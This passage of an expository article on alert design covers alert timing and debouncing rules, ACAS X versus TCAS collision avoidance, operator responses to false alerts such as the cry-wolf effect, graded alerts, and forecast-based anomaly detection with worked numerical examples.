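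Alerting twice, first discreetly and then urgently, partly avoids the trade-off. Jones tested this on 24 students in a driving simulator, with a visual alert at a time to collision of 5.4 seconds and a second alert with sound at 2.4 seconds. When the early alert also marked the dangerous vehicle with a frame on the screen, drivers let 12 of 48 staged hazards reach the late threshold, compared with 22 of 48 when they had no alerts. With an early alert that did not mark the vehicle, the number was 20 of 48, so the earlier timing alone seems to have helped little.

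### Stopping an alert from flickering

Suppose a patient's oxygen saturation stays close to 90%, and the monitor alerts below 90%. Small fluctuations can then repeatedly push the reading below the limit and set off a new alert each time. Designers use several rules to prevent this, but most of them can delay detection.

A delay timer holds back the alert until the reading has stayed beyond the limit for a set time, such as 15 seconds. Shorter dips produce no alert. The nurse learns of every real event 15 seconds later, or later still if one noisy reading on the safe side resets the timer. A timer can also keep an alert active for a while after the reading recovers, which merges several crossings into one alert without delaying the first.

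A dead band uses separate levels for switching an alert on and off. For example, the monitor could alert below 90% and cancel the alert only above 92%. The first alert comes as early as before, but a patient who recovers to 91% and then drops to 85% would not set off a second one. If the designer instead creates the band by lowering the switch-on level to 88%, the first alert also comes later, by a minute for a patient whose saturation falls one point every 30 seconds.

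A lockout period stops the system from giving further alerts for a set time after each one. It doesn't delay the first alert, but if that alert was false and a real event begins during the lockout, the operator may not be alerted until the lockout ends. With a ten-minute lockout, that delay could be nearly ten minutes, unless the designer lets a much worse reading override the lockout.

A consecutive-sample rule requires several readings in a row beyond the limit. Consider a system that takes one reading a minute, with a 2% chance of a false alarm at each reading while the patient is well and an 80% chance of a hit at each reading during a real event. If a single reading is enough, the system gives 1,440 × 0.02, or about 29, false alerts a day. If the readings are independent and each has a probability p of being beyond the limit, the average wait for k of them in a row is

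average number of readings = (1 − p^k) / ((1 − p) × p^k)

Requiring three abnormal readings in a row gives about 127,550 readings, or 89 days, between false alerts when p = 0.02. The same formula with p = 0.8 gives the average time to detect a real event. The table also includes a looser rule, which triggers an alert when at least three of the last four readings are abnormal.

| Rule | Average time between false alerts | Average readings to detect an event |
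|---|---|---|
| 1 reading | 50 minutes | 1.25 |
| 2 in a row | 1.8 days | 2.8 |
| 3 of the last 4 | 30 days | 4.0 |
| 3 in a row | 89 days | 4.8 |

Requiring three readings in a row past the threshold, rather than one, delays the alert by about three and a half minutes on average. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on the lead time. If a nurse must be alerted within five readings, the single-reading rule succeeds more than 99.9% of the time and the three-in-a-row rule only 72% of the time. The three-in-a-row rule is most likely to miss short events, with only a 51% chance of setting off the alert for an event that lasts three readings.

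The designer could also cut false alerts by raising the threshold for a single reading. If the scores form two bell curves of equal width, the 2% and 80% rates correspond to a d′ of about 2.9. To get one false alert every 89 days from single readings, the designer would have to raise the threshold until the hit rate per reading fell to about 8%. Detection would then take about 13 readings on average, compared with 4.8 for three in a row. When readings are independent, requiring several moderately abnormal readings is much better than waiting for a single extreme reading.

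Real readings are rarely independent. A loose sensor stays loose until somebody fixes it, so one false reading makes the next more likely. Suppose 2% of readings are still false overall, but a false reading has a 50% chance of being followed by another. False readings then come in runs, about 14 a day, and a quarter of the runs last at least three readings. The three-in-a-row rule therefore gives 3 or 4 false alerts a day instead of one every 89 days.

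Taking readings more often does not solve this, because three readings in three seconds will probably all come from the same disturbance and add little evidence. A designer should measure how long false excursions usually last and set the delay to outlast most of them, or confirm the reading with a second sensor that does not fail for the same reasons.

### How ACAS X chooses its moment

All these rules add a separate timing condition to a threshold. ACAS X, the planned successor to the airliner collision-avoidance system TCAS II, instead includes timing in its cost calculation.

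TCAS II extends the current paths of two aircraft in straight lines to estimate when they will be closest and how far apart they will be then. It alerts if both the time and the distance are small. It then simulates a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot responds after 5 seconds, and picks the direction that gives more separation (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, 2012). Engineers added many special rules to allow for noisy measurements and for pilots who respond differently.

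Two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 after one crew followed its TCAS instruction and the other followed a contradictory instruction from a controller. TCAS's rules did not allow it to reverse the first crew's instruction.

ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of the best action in each situation. Engineers compute the table from a Markov decision process, a model that assigns a probability and a penalty to each change of state an action could lead to. A state includes the positions and velocities of the aircraft, and the model may need as many as 10 million states. The possible actions are to stay silent or to issue a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb or level off.

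The largest penalty is for a near midair collision, which *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) defines as a separation of less than 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Smaller penalties apply to starting an advisory, strengthening it or reversing its direction. The penalty is also larger for an advisory that requires a larger change in the aircraft's vertical speed.

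The computer fills in the table by dynamic programming, working backward from the moment of a potential collision. The penalties at that moment depend on whether the aircraft collide. For each state one step earlier, the computer calculates where each action is likely to lead, averages the penalties of those next states by their probabilities and adds the penalty for the action itself. It stores the action with the lowest total, along with that total, then uses the stored totals to repeat the calculation one step further back. Kochenderfer and colleagues completed the whole calculation in about 10 minutes on a desktop computer, producing a table of about 300 megabytes.

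A two-step example with invented numbers shows how the result differs from the cost-based threshold of the previous section. Suppose a near collision costs 1,000 units, an advisory costs 20, and the aircraft are still converging one step before the potential collision. Without an advisory, a near collision follows 60% of the time, for an expected cost of 600. An advisory reduces the risk to 5%, for an expected cost of 20 + 50 = 70. The computer therefore stores "advisory" and its cost of 70 for this state.

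One step earlier, the aircraft have a 90% chance of moving apart without any advisory before the next update. Issuing an advisory now leaves a 0.1% risk, so its expected loss is 20 + 1 = 21. Waiting is better because its expected loss is 10% of 70, or 7. A rule that compared alerting now with never alerting would issue the advisory, because the expected loss from never alerting is 10% of 600, or 60.

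In *Hazard Avoidance Alerting with Markov Decision Processes*, Winder and Kuchar say that one advantage of the method over standard designs is that it accounts for later opportunities to alert. But waiting is worthwhile only if a late advisory still works. If a late advisory left a risk of 30% instead of 5%, the stored cost would be 320 and the cost of waiting would be 32, so the system should alert immediately.

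In flight, ACAS X estimates the state of the aircraft once a second from its sensor data. Because the data are noisy, the estimate is a set of possible states with different weights. The system looks these up in the table and either selects an advisory or stays silent.

Kochenderfer and colleagues plotted a simplified version of the table in which pilots always take exactly 5 seconds to respond. In the last 5 seconds, the best action is not to alert, because pilots could not respond in time. The table also delays some alerts when two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, until it becomes clearer which one will end up higher. TCAS does not delay these alerts, which surprised many people who had worked on it for years.

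The new system also flickered at first. Holland and colleagues report that in one simulated encounter, the first version reversed its advisory ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The developers raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite, which works like a permanent lockout. After this and other changes, ACAS X reversed its advisories about two-thirds less often than TCAS.

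### Results and deployment

More than 80% of TCAS resolution advisories in the United States occur during normal operations, according to Holland and colleagues. About half involve aircraft deliberately flying 500 feet apart vertically in visual conditions. When two level aircraft approach head-on with that separation, TCAS always alerts and the tuned version of ACAS X does not.

In early simulations by Kochenderfer and colleagues, ACAS X reduced collision risk by 47% and alerts by 40% compared with TCAS. However, it gave 38% more advisories during approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, which the developers had not included in the model used to compute the table.

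Holland and colleagues tested a later version on millions of simulated encounters. They measured safety by the risk ratio, the probability of a near midair collision with the system divided by the probability without it. The ratio was 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for ACAS X, a reduction of 59%. They also replayed more than 100,000 real encounters to count alerts. The number of alerts fell by 59% according to their abstract and summary table, but by 50% according to one passage. Instructions to climb or descend, which disrupt a flight most, fell by only 28%.

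The safety benefit looks smaller in Europe. In 2019, SESAR, the European air traffic research program, evaluated a later version of ACAS Xa, the variant for airliners, and found a 16% improvement in safety if every aircraft in the required fleet carried it. Alerts fell by 90% in encounters where one aircraft levels off 1,000 feet from another. But very close encounters without a corrective advisory were twice as common as with TCAS, and complex sequences of advisories were also more frequent. SESAR concluded that the benefits depend more on crews following advisories faithfully than they do with TCAS. This is a reason for caution about all of these percentages, because they come from simulations with modeled pilots.

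Airlines have been slow to get ACAS Xa. The FAA's standard for it took effect in February 2020, and the agency stopped accepting applications for new TCAS II equipment in March 2022. But Maggard (2023) told manufacturers in *Collision Avoidance Systems* that, by September 2023, the FAA had not certified any ACAS Xa unit or received an application for one. European rules did not yet allow ACAS Xa. Suppliers were still offering the older system in 2026. Aviation Week's *Partnership Unveils Boeing 757, 767 ADS-B In Retrofits* describes a package that includes a TCAS unit for 757s and 767s without the newer displays.

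The Potomac collision has increased the pressure to replace TCAS. Autonomy Global's *ACAS X Takes Aviation Safety to a Higher Level* describes an MIT simulation of that accident in which only ACAS Xr, the variant for helicopters, consistently prevented the collision. AVI-GO's *ALERT Act Passes House; Business Jet Operators Temporarily Exempt from Mandatory Retrofit* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would require ACAS X and ADS-B In on large airliners that already have to carry TCAS. ADS-B In receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast. House and Senate negotiators announced an agreement in principle on November 17. The terms described in Walsh's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (2026) include ADS-B In but not ACAS X, and Congress had not yet passed the final legislation.

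## How operators respond to imperfect alerts

In the simulations of ACAS X, researchers program how pilots respond to an advisory. Real operators learn how often a system is wrong and adjust. After many false alerts, they tend to respond slowly or not at all, and after many misses, they start checking the data themselves even when there is no alert. Either habit may be sensible, but it can change which threshold is best.

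### Compliance and reliance

The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer analyzed these responses in 2001 and 2004 under the names compliance and reliance. False alerts should reduce compliance. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. Misses should reduce reliance, because an operator who cannot assume that no alert means no problem has to take time from other work to check the raw data. A lower threshold produces more false alerts and fewer misses, so it should reduce compliance and increase reliance.

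The effect of a lower threshold on the operator's other work is harder to predict. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, describe two opposing effects. The operator can look away more safely while the system is silent, but has more alerts to check. They note that earlier experiments had given ambiguous results.

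*System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, by Getty and his coauthors, is the classic laboratory test of the cry-wolf effect. Participants had to keep a moving marker on target while a detector sometimes warned them of a danger. Bonuses and penalties encouraged both accurate tracking and quick responses to warnings. People responded quickly when the warnings' positive predictive value was high, and most responses were slow when it was low. At middle-to-low values, response times formed a fast cluster and a slow one, so an average would have matched few actual responses.

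Getty and colleagues also found that these strategies were close to the best possible for the payoffs. As an invented example, suppose a participant loses 5 points by dropping the tracking task at once and 20 points by responding slowly to a real danger. Responding at once is worthwhile only if the positive predictive value is above 25%. At 10%, a participant who finishes tracking first loses an average of 2 points per warning, instead of 5. Telling this person to take every warning seriously would lower their score. The cry-wolf effect can therefore be a reasonable response to a poor alerting rule, although operators outside the laboratory rarely know the payoffs this well.

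Another common response, probability matching, is harder to defend. People who know that 80% of a system's alerts are correct tend to respond to about 80% of them, and if only 20% are correct, they respond to about 20%. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton documented this in 1995, and Clark and Bustamante (2008) describe it in *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays*.

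Suppose all the alerts look the same and the operator has no other information. With 100 alerts and a positive predictive value of 80%, an operator who matches their response rate to that value acts on 80 alerts, chosen more or less at random. Those include 64 of the 80 real events, so the operator ignores the other 16. At a positive predictive value of 20%, the operator acts on 20 alerts, which include 4 of the 20 real events, and again ignores 16. The operator would do better to act on every alert if the average alert justifies a response, and on none if it does not.

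### A test with student pilots

Wickens and Colcombe varied the alert threshold while pilots did two tasks at once. Each pilot used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a rectangle, a rough substitute for flying, while a small display in the corner of the screen showed other aircraft. A new aircraft appeared every 10 seconds. About half were conflicts, meaning they were on course to pass within 3 miles, and the pilot had to click on those. An automated alert helped, but it was wrong about one aircraft in four.

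Twelve pilots used an alert that produced 10 misses and 10 false alerts for every 80 aircraft. Twelve others used one with a lower threshold, which produced 4 misses and 16 false alerts. The pilots with the lower threshold were much better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic (d′ of 3.38 versus 1.89). Their tracking errors were also about 11% smaller, as one would expect if they spent less time checking the traffic display. Overall response times did not differ significantly, but the pilots with the lower threshold responded more slowly when the tracking task was easy.

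These results support designers' usual preference for false alerts over misses, but they hardly test the cry-wolf effect. By the article's counts, the positive predictive value fell only from 78% to 72%, so the average alert was almost as credible as before. Wickens and Colcombe advise caution about much lower thresholds and rare events, where fewer than half the alerts may be correct.

The study also could not fully explain the large gain in accuracy. The detector's d′ was only slightly higher in the second group (1.54 compared with 1.33). The study suggests that pilots who responded later saw more of the conflict develop, but this can't be the whole explanation if response times were about the same overall.

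Colcombe's dissertation, which covers four experiments with the same kind of display, reaches the opposite conclusion about the concurrent task. Higher false-alarm rates led to larger tracking errors and less accurate working memory. So the effect of the threshold on the concurrent task is unsettled, even within one research program.

When misses and false alerts were equally common, pilots detected conflicts more accurately with a voice saying "conflict conflict" than with a red border around the display, and the voice did not disturb their tracking. With the lower threshold, which produced more alerts, tracking was slightly worse with the voice than with the border, although the difference was not quite significant. Wickens and Colcombe think spoken alerts pull attention away from the current task more strongly when they are more frequent.

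Their way of measuring compliance and reliance is useful for other studies. They measured compliance by how quickly pilots responded after a correct alert, and reliance by how slowly they noticed a conflict that the system had missed. With simple on-off alerts, both measures were higher at the lower threshold, although Meyer's account predicts that compliance should fall. (The article's discussion section gives the opposite result for reliance.)

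### Do false alerts also reduce reliance?

In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had 32 students do a tracking task and watch for system failures with an automated aid. Misses reduced only reliance, but false alerts reduced both reliance and compliance. Wiczorek and Meyer cite two later studies with the same asymmetry. This makes the effect of a new threshold harder for a designer to predict than if false alerts affected only compliance.

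There are two main explanations. False alerts may be more noticeable than misses and so do more damage to trust in the whole system. Or reliance may be more fragile than compliance, because people hate to miss a dangerous event and stop trusting the absence of an alert at the first sign that the system is unreliable.

Wiczorek and Meyer looked for the asymmetry in an experiment with 72 students, who saw a blurry picture of nine digits for one second and had to decide, with the help of an automated cue, whether it contained a 3. They gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 10 for a wrong one. They could give up 2 points to see the picture again for three seconds, which was worthwhile if it raised their chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points. Half of them believed they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, while the other half did the same task as "tissue categorization"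 with a decision aid.

When the cue was prone to false alarms, students in the cancer condition often rechecked both the alerts and the "no target" cues, while students given the neutral description rechecked far less. When the cue was prone to misses, students mostly rechecked the "no target" cues, whatever the description. Even when both kinds of cue were correct 80% of the time, students rechecked "no target" cues more often, which supports the idea that reliance is fragile.

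The evidence for the asymmetry is weaker than this pattern suggests, because the test for whether the type of system changed which cues people rechecked was not statistically significant. The experiment does show that the same false-alarm rate can produce different behavior depending on what people think is at stake. People with access to the underlying data often check a doubtful alert instead of ignoring it, which is safer but takes time.

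### The 70% figure

Designers sometimes hear that an aid less than about 70% reliable is worse than no aid. The figure comes from *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), in which Wickens and Dixon pooled 35 results from 20 earlier studies. They fitted a line relating the aid's reliability to how much better or worse people performed with it than without it. On that line, performance was the same with and without the aid at a reliability of about 70%.

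Wickens and Colcombe put the limit at a reliability of around 0.75, which they equate with a d′ of 1.35. Reliability here means the share of all cases, both events and harmless ones, that the aid classifies correctly. The two numbers match if half of all cases are events and the threshold is halfway between the peaks of the two bell curves, because Φ(1.35/2) is 0.75. On the same assumptions, a reliability of 0.70 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.05.

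This measure is misleading when events are rare. The hospital system in the earlier examples classifies 841 of its 1,000 patients correctly, a reliability of 84%. A system that never alerted would classify the 900 patients who stay well correctly and score 90%, or 99.9% if the base rate were 1 in 1,000.

It is also easy to confuse reliability with positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. Clark and Bustamante cite the 70% figure in an article that elsewhere uses "reliability" to mean positive predictive value. The two measures can differ widely when events are rare. In the earlier example, where the event occurs once in 1,000 cases, the detector has a reliability of 95% and a positive predictive value of 2%. A designer who required 70% of alerts to be correct would have to reject almost every warning system for rare accidents, including many that are worth having.

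The figure measures how people use an aid, and an unreliable aid can still provide useful information. Suppose an operator working alone classifies 77% of cases correctly, half the cases are events, and the operator's errors are independent of the aid's. Adding an aid that is right 70% of the time could raise the operator's accuracy to about 81%, if the operator required the right amount of extra evidence before contradicting it. An aid that is right 60% of the time could still raise accuracy to 78%. But an operator who always followed the 70% aid would drop from 77% to 70%.

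People do worse with such aids because they keep depending on them when they would be better off ignoring them. The amount of harm depends on how well they perform without help and how busy they are. The 70% figure is a reasonable warning sign for tasks like those in the pooled experiments, where the operator is busy and events are fairly common, but it is not a minimum standard for something like a smoke detector, where events are rare.

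### The cry-wolf effect in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers may respond to alerts differently from laboratory participants, because controllers watch the traffic all day, while participants often know little about a danger beyond the alert itself. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), by Wickens, Rice and colleagues, notes that the cry-wolf effect had been partly blamed for some aircraft collisions. The researchers investigated whether the effect was actually present.

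A conference version of the work, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, describes radar tracks surrounding 497 conflict alerts at five facilities. For each alert, the researchers determined whether it was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, how long that took and whether the aircraft lost separation, meaning they came closer together than the rules allow. 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore more of the true ones or respond to them later, and aircraft there did not lose separation more often. Controllers often acted before the alert came on.

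This is good evidence against a strong cry-wolf effect among these controllers, but five facilities are too few to rule out a modest one. The influence of an alert is also hard to measure when controllers act before it, because they would probably have acted at the same time without it. The results most likely differ from those in the laboratory because the controllers had their own view of the traffic and could dismiss a false alert without losing trust in the next one.

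A missing response is poor evidence of a cry-wolf effect. Controllers did not respond to a large share of the conflict alerts that Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai analyzed in *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control* (2007). According to the NTSB, no operational error followed any of these alerts. Many were brief or concerned situations that resolved themselves.

The reassuring result also may not hold for alerts that are almost never useful. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 91% of minimum-altitude warnings along the routes between airports were nuisance alerts, a much higher share than for conflict alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) describes a more extreme case in West African upper airspace, where experts judged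 313 of the 315 conflict alerts produced over 11 months to be false. A controller there could work for months without receiving a correct alert, and might not respond promptly when one came.

### The conflict alert before the Washington collision

The midair collision near Reagan National Airport has some features of a cry-wolf accident. The alert tone was audible during 18 of the controllers' radio transmissions in the half hour before the collision. Display recordings for the last 18 minutes show five separate alerts, or one every three to four minutes. Controllers told the NTSB that alerts were "pretty common", that many involved aircraft already flying apart, and that an alert could continue after they had dealt with the conflict.

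But the controller did respond to this alert, 6 seconds after it began, and the end of another radio exchange took up part of that time. The aircraft were 1.6 miles apart when the alert began, according to the NTSB's presentation on air traffic control. The assistant controller also remembered hearing it. The supervisor did not, but the NTSB concluded that his long time on position and complacency had probably made him less alert in general.

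Frequent false alerts could also change how a person responds to a real conflict by making it feel routine. But the NTSB attributes the controller's decision to ask a short question instead of issuing a full safety alert to his workload and lack of time, and does not blame earlier alerts.

Katherine Wilson, who chaired the investigation's group on air traffic control and human performance, called desensitization "a concern" in a presentation at the board's meeting, and the NTSB writes in its analysis that high rates of nuisance alerts may lead to poor responses. The board's formal finding, however, is about the alert's uniform presentation. It concluded that showing how severe a conflict is would reduce controllers' mental load and would probably speed up their reactions to the most critical alerts. The accident therefore shows how many nuisance alerts controllers were getting, but it is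 not evidence that those alerts delayed the response that night.

### Operators who disagree with the alert

An operator can also take an alert seriously and still do something else. In a 1993 survey, pilots reported that they had intentionally not followed about a quarter of the commands they received from the collision-avoidance system TCAS II. This matters because TCAS calculates its commands assuming that the pilot will begin a firm climb or descent within 5 seconds.

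*Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997) describes a flight simulator study of this problem. Eighteen airline pilots, who averaged about 15,200 flight hours, flew approaches while another aircraft approached a parallel runway and sometimes turned toward them. In most runs, a system based on TCAS indicated when and how to avoid it.

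In about 40% of the approaches with commands, the pilots' maneuvers did not meet the standard that TCAS assumes. The commands did influence pilots, since about 75% of their maneuvers differed from what the system would have commanded when it was off. Slow reactions explain only part of the disagreement, since only 61% of maneuvers matched the command even among pilots who reacted within 5 seconds. Many pilots turned, although TCAS commands only climbs and descents, and those who turned were less likely to follow the vertical command.

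Near misses were rarest when pilots saw the TCAS command and followed it, and most common when they saw no command and chose a maneuver that TCAS would not have chosen. Pilots who saw the command but did not follow it exactly still kept at least 1,000 feet from the other aircraft more often than pilots who saw no command, probably because the alert itself made them act.

Some of the disagreement came from the traffic displays. Pritchett and Hansman tested improved displays that showed where the other aircraft should be on its approach. Pilots strongly preferred them, rating the combination of improved displays 11 times as high as the standard one. Yet with the improved displays, pilots followed TCAS commands less often and had more near misses. The displays drew attention to how far the other aircraft had strayed sideways, while TCAS commands also depend on how fast the two aircraft are converging.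 The pilots probably made their own decision from the most visible information and then compared it with the command.

A follow-up experiment without alerts supported this explanation. Participants pressed a button when they thought the other aircraft was coming toward them, then chose an escape maneuver. Their choices fit criteria different from those automatic systems use.

In a final experiment, Pritchett and Hansman drew the system's alerting criteria on the traffic display. One version showed a zone between the two approach paths that neither aircraft should enter, and another showed a boundary based on the probability of a collision. Participants who could see the criteria reacted more consistently.

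Consistent reactions are valuable in an encounter where each pilot's safety depends on what the other one does, but they are not necessarily better, because people could follow a poor criterion just as consistently. The improved displays from the first experiment also show that adding information can backfire if it suggests a different criterion from the one the system uses. A picture of the situation shown with an alert should make it clear why the system has alerted.

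### Graded alerts

A simple alert looks the same whether the score is just above the threshold or far above it. A graded alert, or "likelihood alarm" in the research literature, has two or more levels that show how likely the event is. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the idea in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988). The levels are meant to help operators respond quickly to strong alerts and fit weak ones around their other work.

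The hospital from the earlier examples could keep its threshold at 1.0 and add a second at 2.0. Scores above 2.0 would produce a red alert, and scores between 1.0 and 2.0 would produce an amber one.

| Level | Patients who deteriorate | Patients who stay well | Share who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 50 | 21 | 70% |
| Amber | 34 | 122 | 22% |
| No alert | 16 | 757 | 2% |

With only one level of alert, 37% of alerts are correct. Nurses who respond to alerts at that same rate would visit 84 of the 227 patients with alerts and reach about 31 of those who deteriorate. If they instead matched their response rate to the share of correct alerts at each level, red and amber, they would still make 84 visits but reach about 43 patients who deteriorate. Visiting every red patient and no amber ones would reach 50 in only 71 visits.

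However, a simple alert with its threshold at 2.0 would lead to the same 71 visits and reach the same 50 patients. The amber level is useful only if nurses treat it differently from silence, for example by checking amber patients when they have time. A fair test therefore has to compare a graded alert with simple alerts at both a strict threshold and the usual low one.

Experiments on graded alerts have had mixed results. According to Wickens and Colcombe, Sorkin and his coauthors found that graded alerts improved performance on the monitoring task when the tracking task was difficult, but did not affect tracking. St. John and Manes (2002) found that graded visual information made people more accurate at a search task, but their participants had no other task to do at the same time.

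Clark and Bustamante found that graded alerts had a large benefit over simple ones when engine problems were unlikely. Forty students flew a simulated aircraft, keeping it level, managing the fuel and deciding which engine alerts to investigate. When the probability of an engine problem was 10%, their accuracy score was 0.51 with simple alerts and 0.77 with graded ones. When the probability was 90%, the score was 0.50 with both.

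On this scale, a person who cannot tell true alerts from false ones scores about 0.5. All the simple alerts looked the same, so the students had no basis for choosing between them before opening the additional engine data. At 90% they investigated almost every alert, whatever its level, so grading could not improve their score. The experiment shows that people will use the levels when most alerts are false, but it covered only the decision to investigate, not whether they then handled the engine problems better.

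Wickens and Colcombe tested graded alerts in both their experiments and found no general benefit. The alert was red for a predicted conflict and amber for a borderline case, or a voice said "conflict conflict" or "traffic traffic". In the experiment with equal numbers of misses and false alerts, tracking errors were about 7% larger with graded alerts than with simple ones, mainly because of the colored version. In the other experiment, the colored version slowed responses when the tracking task was difficult. Colcombe's dissertation also found that graded alerts did not offset the drawbacks of a low threshold.

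A likely reason is that the amber level gave pilots little information in this task. In the first experiment, 10 of the 21 aircraft with an amber alert (48%) were on a conflict course, but so were about half of all the aircraft. An amber alert therefore only identified the cases that were hard to judge, which the pilot still had to judge. In the hospital example, by contrast, an amber alert raises the probability of deterioration from 10% to 22%, and a red one raises it to 70%.

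These studies differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion, but grading alerts seems most promising when events are rare, most alerts are false and the operator cannot easily check them. When real events are common, an intermediate level that means "perhaps" is probably not worth the effort of interpreting. The designer should also check that the levels differ in how often they are correct, which only requires counting past alerts.

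After the Washington collision, the NTSB recommended that the FAA make conflict alerts more noticeable and meaningful "based on the severity of the conflict", and train controllers to use them. Severity differs from likelihood, since two aircraft with a small chance of colliding in ten seconds may be in a more severe conflict than two that are almost certain to come too close in two minutes. An FAA manager told the board that the software could already use different colors or sounds depending on which of the three algorithms had triggered the alert. That would help a controller tell a projected conflict from one based on the aircraft's current positions, but the FAA would still have to find out how often each algorithm is right.

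## Highlighting changes from what the operator expects

Even a graded alert may concern a problem the operator already knows about, as many conflict alerts in air traffic control do. A system can reduce such alerts by highlighting only what differs from the normal or expected state. It forecasts a signal's value, subtracts the forecast from the observed value, and alerts if the difference is large or improbable.

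### A limit on the difference

Traffic on an internet link usually rises during the day and falls at night. Suppose a link normally carries 200 megabits per second at 3 a.m. and 900 at 3 p.m. The table compares a fixed limit of 1,000 with a limit of 4 standard deviations (SD) from the normal level for that time of day.

| Time | Normal | SD | Observed | Fixed limit | Difference | Limit on the difference |
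|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 a.m. | 200 | 30 | 500 | Silent | +10 SD | Alert |
| 3 p.m. | 900 | 60 | 1,020 | Alert | +2 SD | Silent |
| 3 p.m. | 900 | 60 | 500 | Silent | −6.7 SD | Alert |

A flow of 500 megabits is far too high for the middle of the night, but in the afternoon it is so low that some equipment may have failed. The technician would have to set a fixed limit below 500 to catch the night-time surge, and it would then alert every afternoon.

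The simplest way to get a forecast is exponential smoothing, which corrects the last forecast by part of its error:

next forecast = α × latest observation + (1 − α) × latest forecast

The constant α is between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the forecast follow the data more closely. Brutlag's *Aberrant Behavior Detection in Time Series for Network Monitoring* describes a more elaborate method, Holt-Winters forecasting, which the internet service WebTV used in 2000. It adds up a baseline, a trend and an effect for the time of day, and updates all three by smoothing. It also draws a band around the forecast, which is wider at times of day when traffic usually varies more. Alerting on every reading outside the band gave many false alerts, so by default the software alerts only when at least seven readings in a window of nine are outside it.

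Holt-Winters forecasting may not be worth its extra complexity over simple exponential smoothing. Münz and Carle, in *Application of Forecasting Techniques and Control Charts for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, tried both methods on about seven weeks of traffic from a regional internet provider in Germany, measured every five minutes. Simple smoothing with an α of 0.5 did about as well as Holt-Winters, probably because a daily cycle changes very little in five minutes.

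One night the forecast errors revealed three hours of heavy email traffic, a sign of a spam attack or a worm. A fixed limit on total traffic would have missed the event, because the total was not extraordinarily high. But most of the alerts were nuisance alerts caused by people downloading large files.

Changing the signal helped more than changing the forecast. Münz and Carle also counted connections through a port (a numbered channel) that Windows computers use to share files and worms often exploit. All 13 alerts on that count came from computers scanning the network for others to connect to. Ordinary users rarely cause sudden changes in this count, so a deviation is much more likely to matter.

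### Adding up small deviations

A limit on single differences is slow to detect a small but lasting change. The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, instead keeps a running total of the differences. With each difference measured in standard deviations, the rule is

new total = old total + difference − K, or 0 if that is negative

alert when the total exceeds h

The allowance K makes the total fall back toward zero while the signal is normal. According to Münz and Carle, typical settings are a K of 0.5 and an h of 4 or 5. A second total, with the sign of the differences reversed, detects decreases.

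In this invented run, with an h of 5, the signal has risen by about one standard deviation from the third reading on:

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 4.3 | 5.1 |

The system alerts at the tenth reading, although no single difference reached 2. The almost normal eighth reading lowered the total only slightly, but it could have reset a delay timer to zero.

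If the differences are independent and follow a bell curve, a CUSUM that watches for both increases and decreases with these settings gives one false alert per 465 readings on average. It detects a lasting shift of one standard deviation after about 10 readings. To match that false alert rate, a limit on single readings would have to be set at 3.07 standard deviations, and it would take about 52 readings to detect the same shift.

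This advantage can disappear if the forecast adapts quickly. Ignoring noise, suppose a signal jumps by two standard deviations and stays there. Measured against a fixed baseline, every difference is 2, so the total goes 1.5, 3.0, 4.5, 6.0, and the system alerts at the fourth reading. Measured against exponential smoothing with an α of 0.5, the differences are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, because the forecast catches up with the new level. The total peaks at 2.0 and then falls, so the system never alerts.

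For this reason, Münz and Carle found no benefit from CUSUM in their data. It raised 15 alerts on the total traffic, compared with 11 for a simple limit on each forecast error, and they could not link some of the extra alerts to anything unusual. CUSUM therefore works best with a baseline that changes slowly or not at all.

### Unusual data and surprised operators

Both methods find what is unusual in the data, but the operator may already expect it. Brutlag gives an example from May 31, 2000, when traffic on a WebTV link left the forecast band twice, for about two hours each time. The service had been shut down early that morning for scheduled work, which the model had no information about. The shutdown may have caused the whole disturbance, in which case, Brutlag notes, the technician would regard the alert as a false positive.

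A system with more information than the operator may assign a high probability to an event that the operator does not expect. To find surprises, the system therefore needs a separate model of what the operator expects. An observation is a surprise if it is improbable under that model, whatever its probability under the system's own model.

JamBayes, a traffic forecasting service for Seattle, used two models in this way. Horvitz, Apacible and colleagues (2005), in *Prediction, Expectation, and Surprise*, describe how they built it at Microsoft, where more than 2,500 people used it every day. It covered 22 bottlenecks on the area's highways and forecast when each would jam or clear. The main model drew on road sensors, accident reports, weather, holidays and major sports events. Its forecasts of when a jam would clear were within 15 minutes of the truth 65–87% of the time, depending on the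 bottleneck. (They counted any forecast of an hour or more as correct if the jam lasted longer than an hour.)

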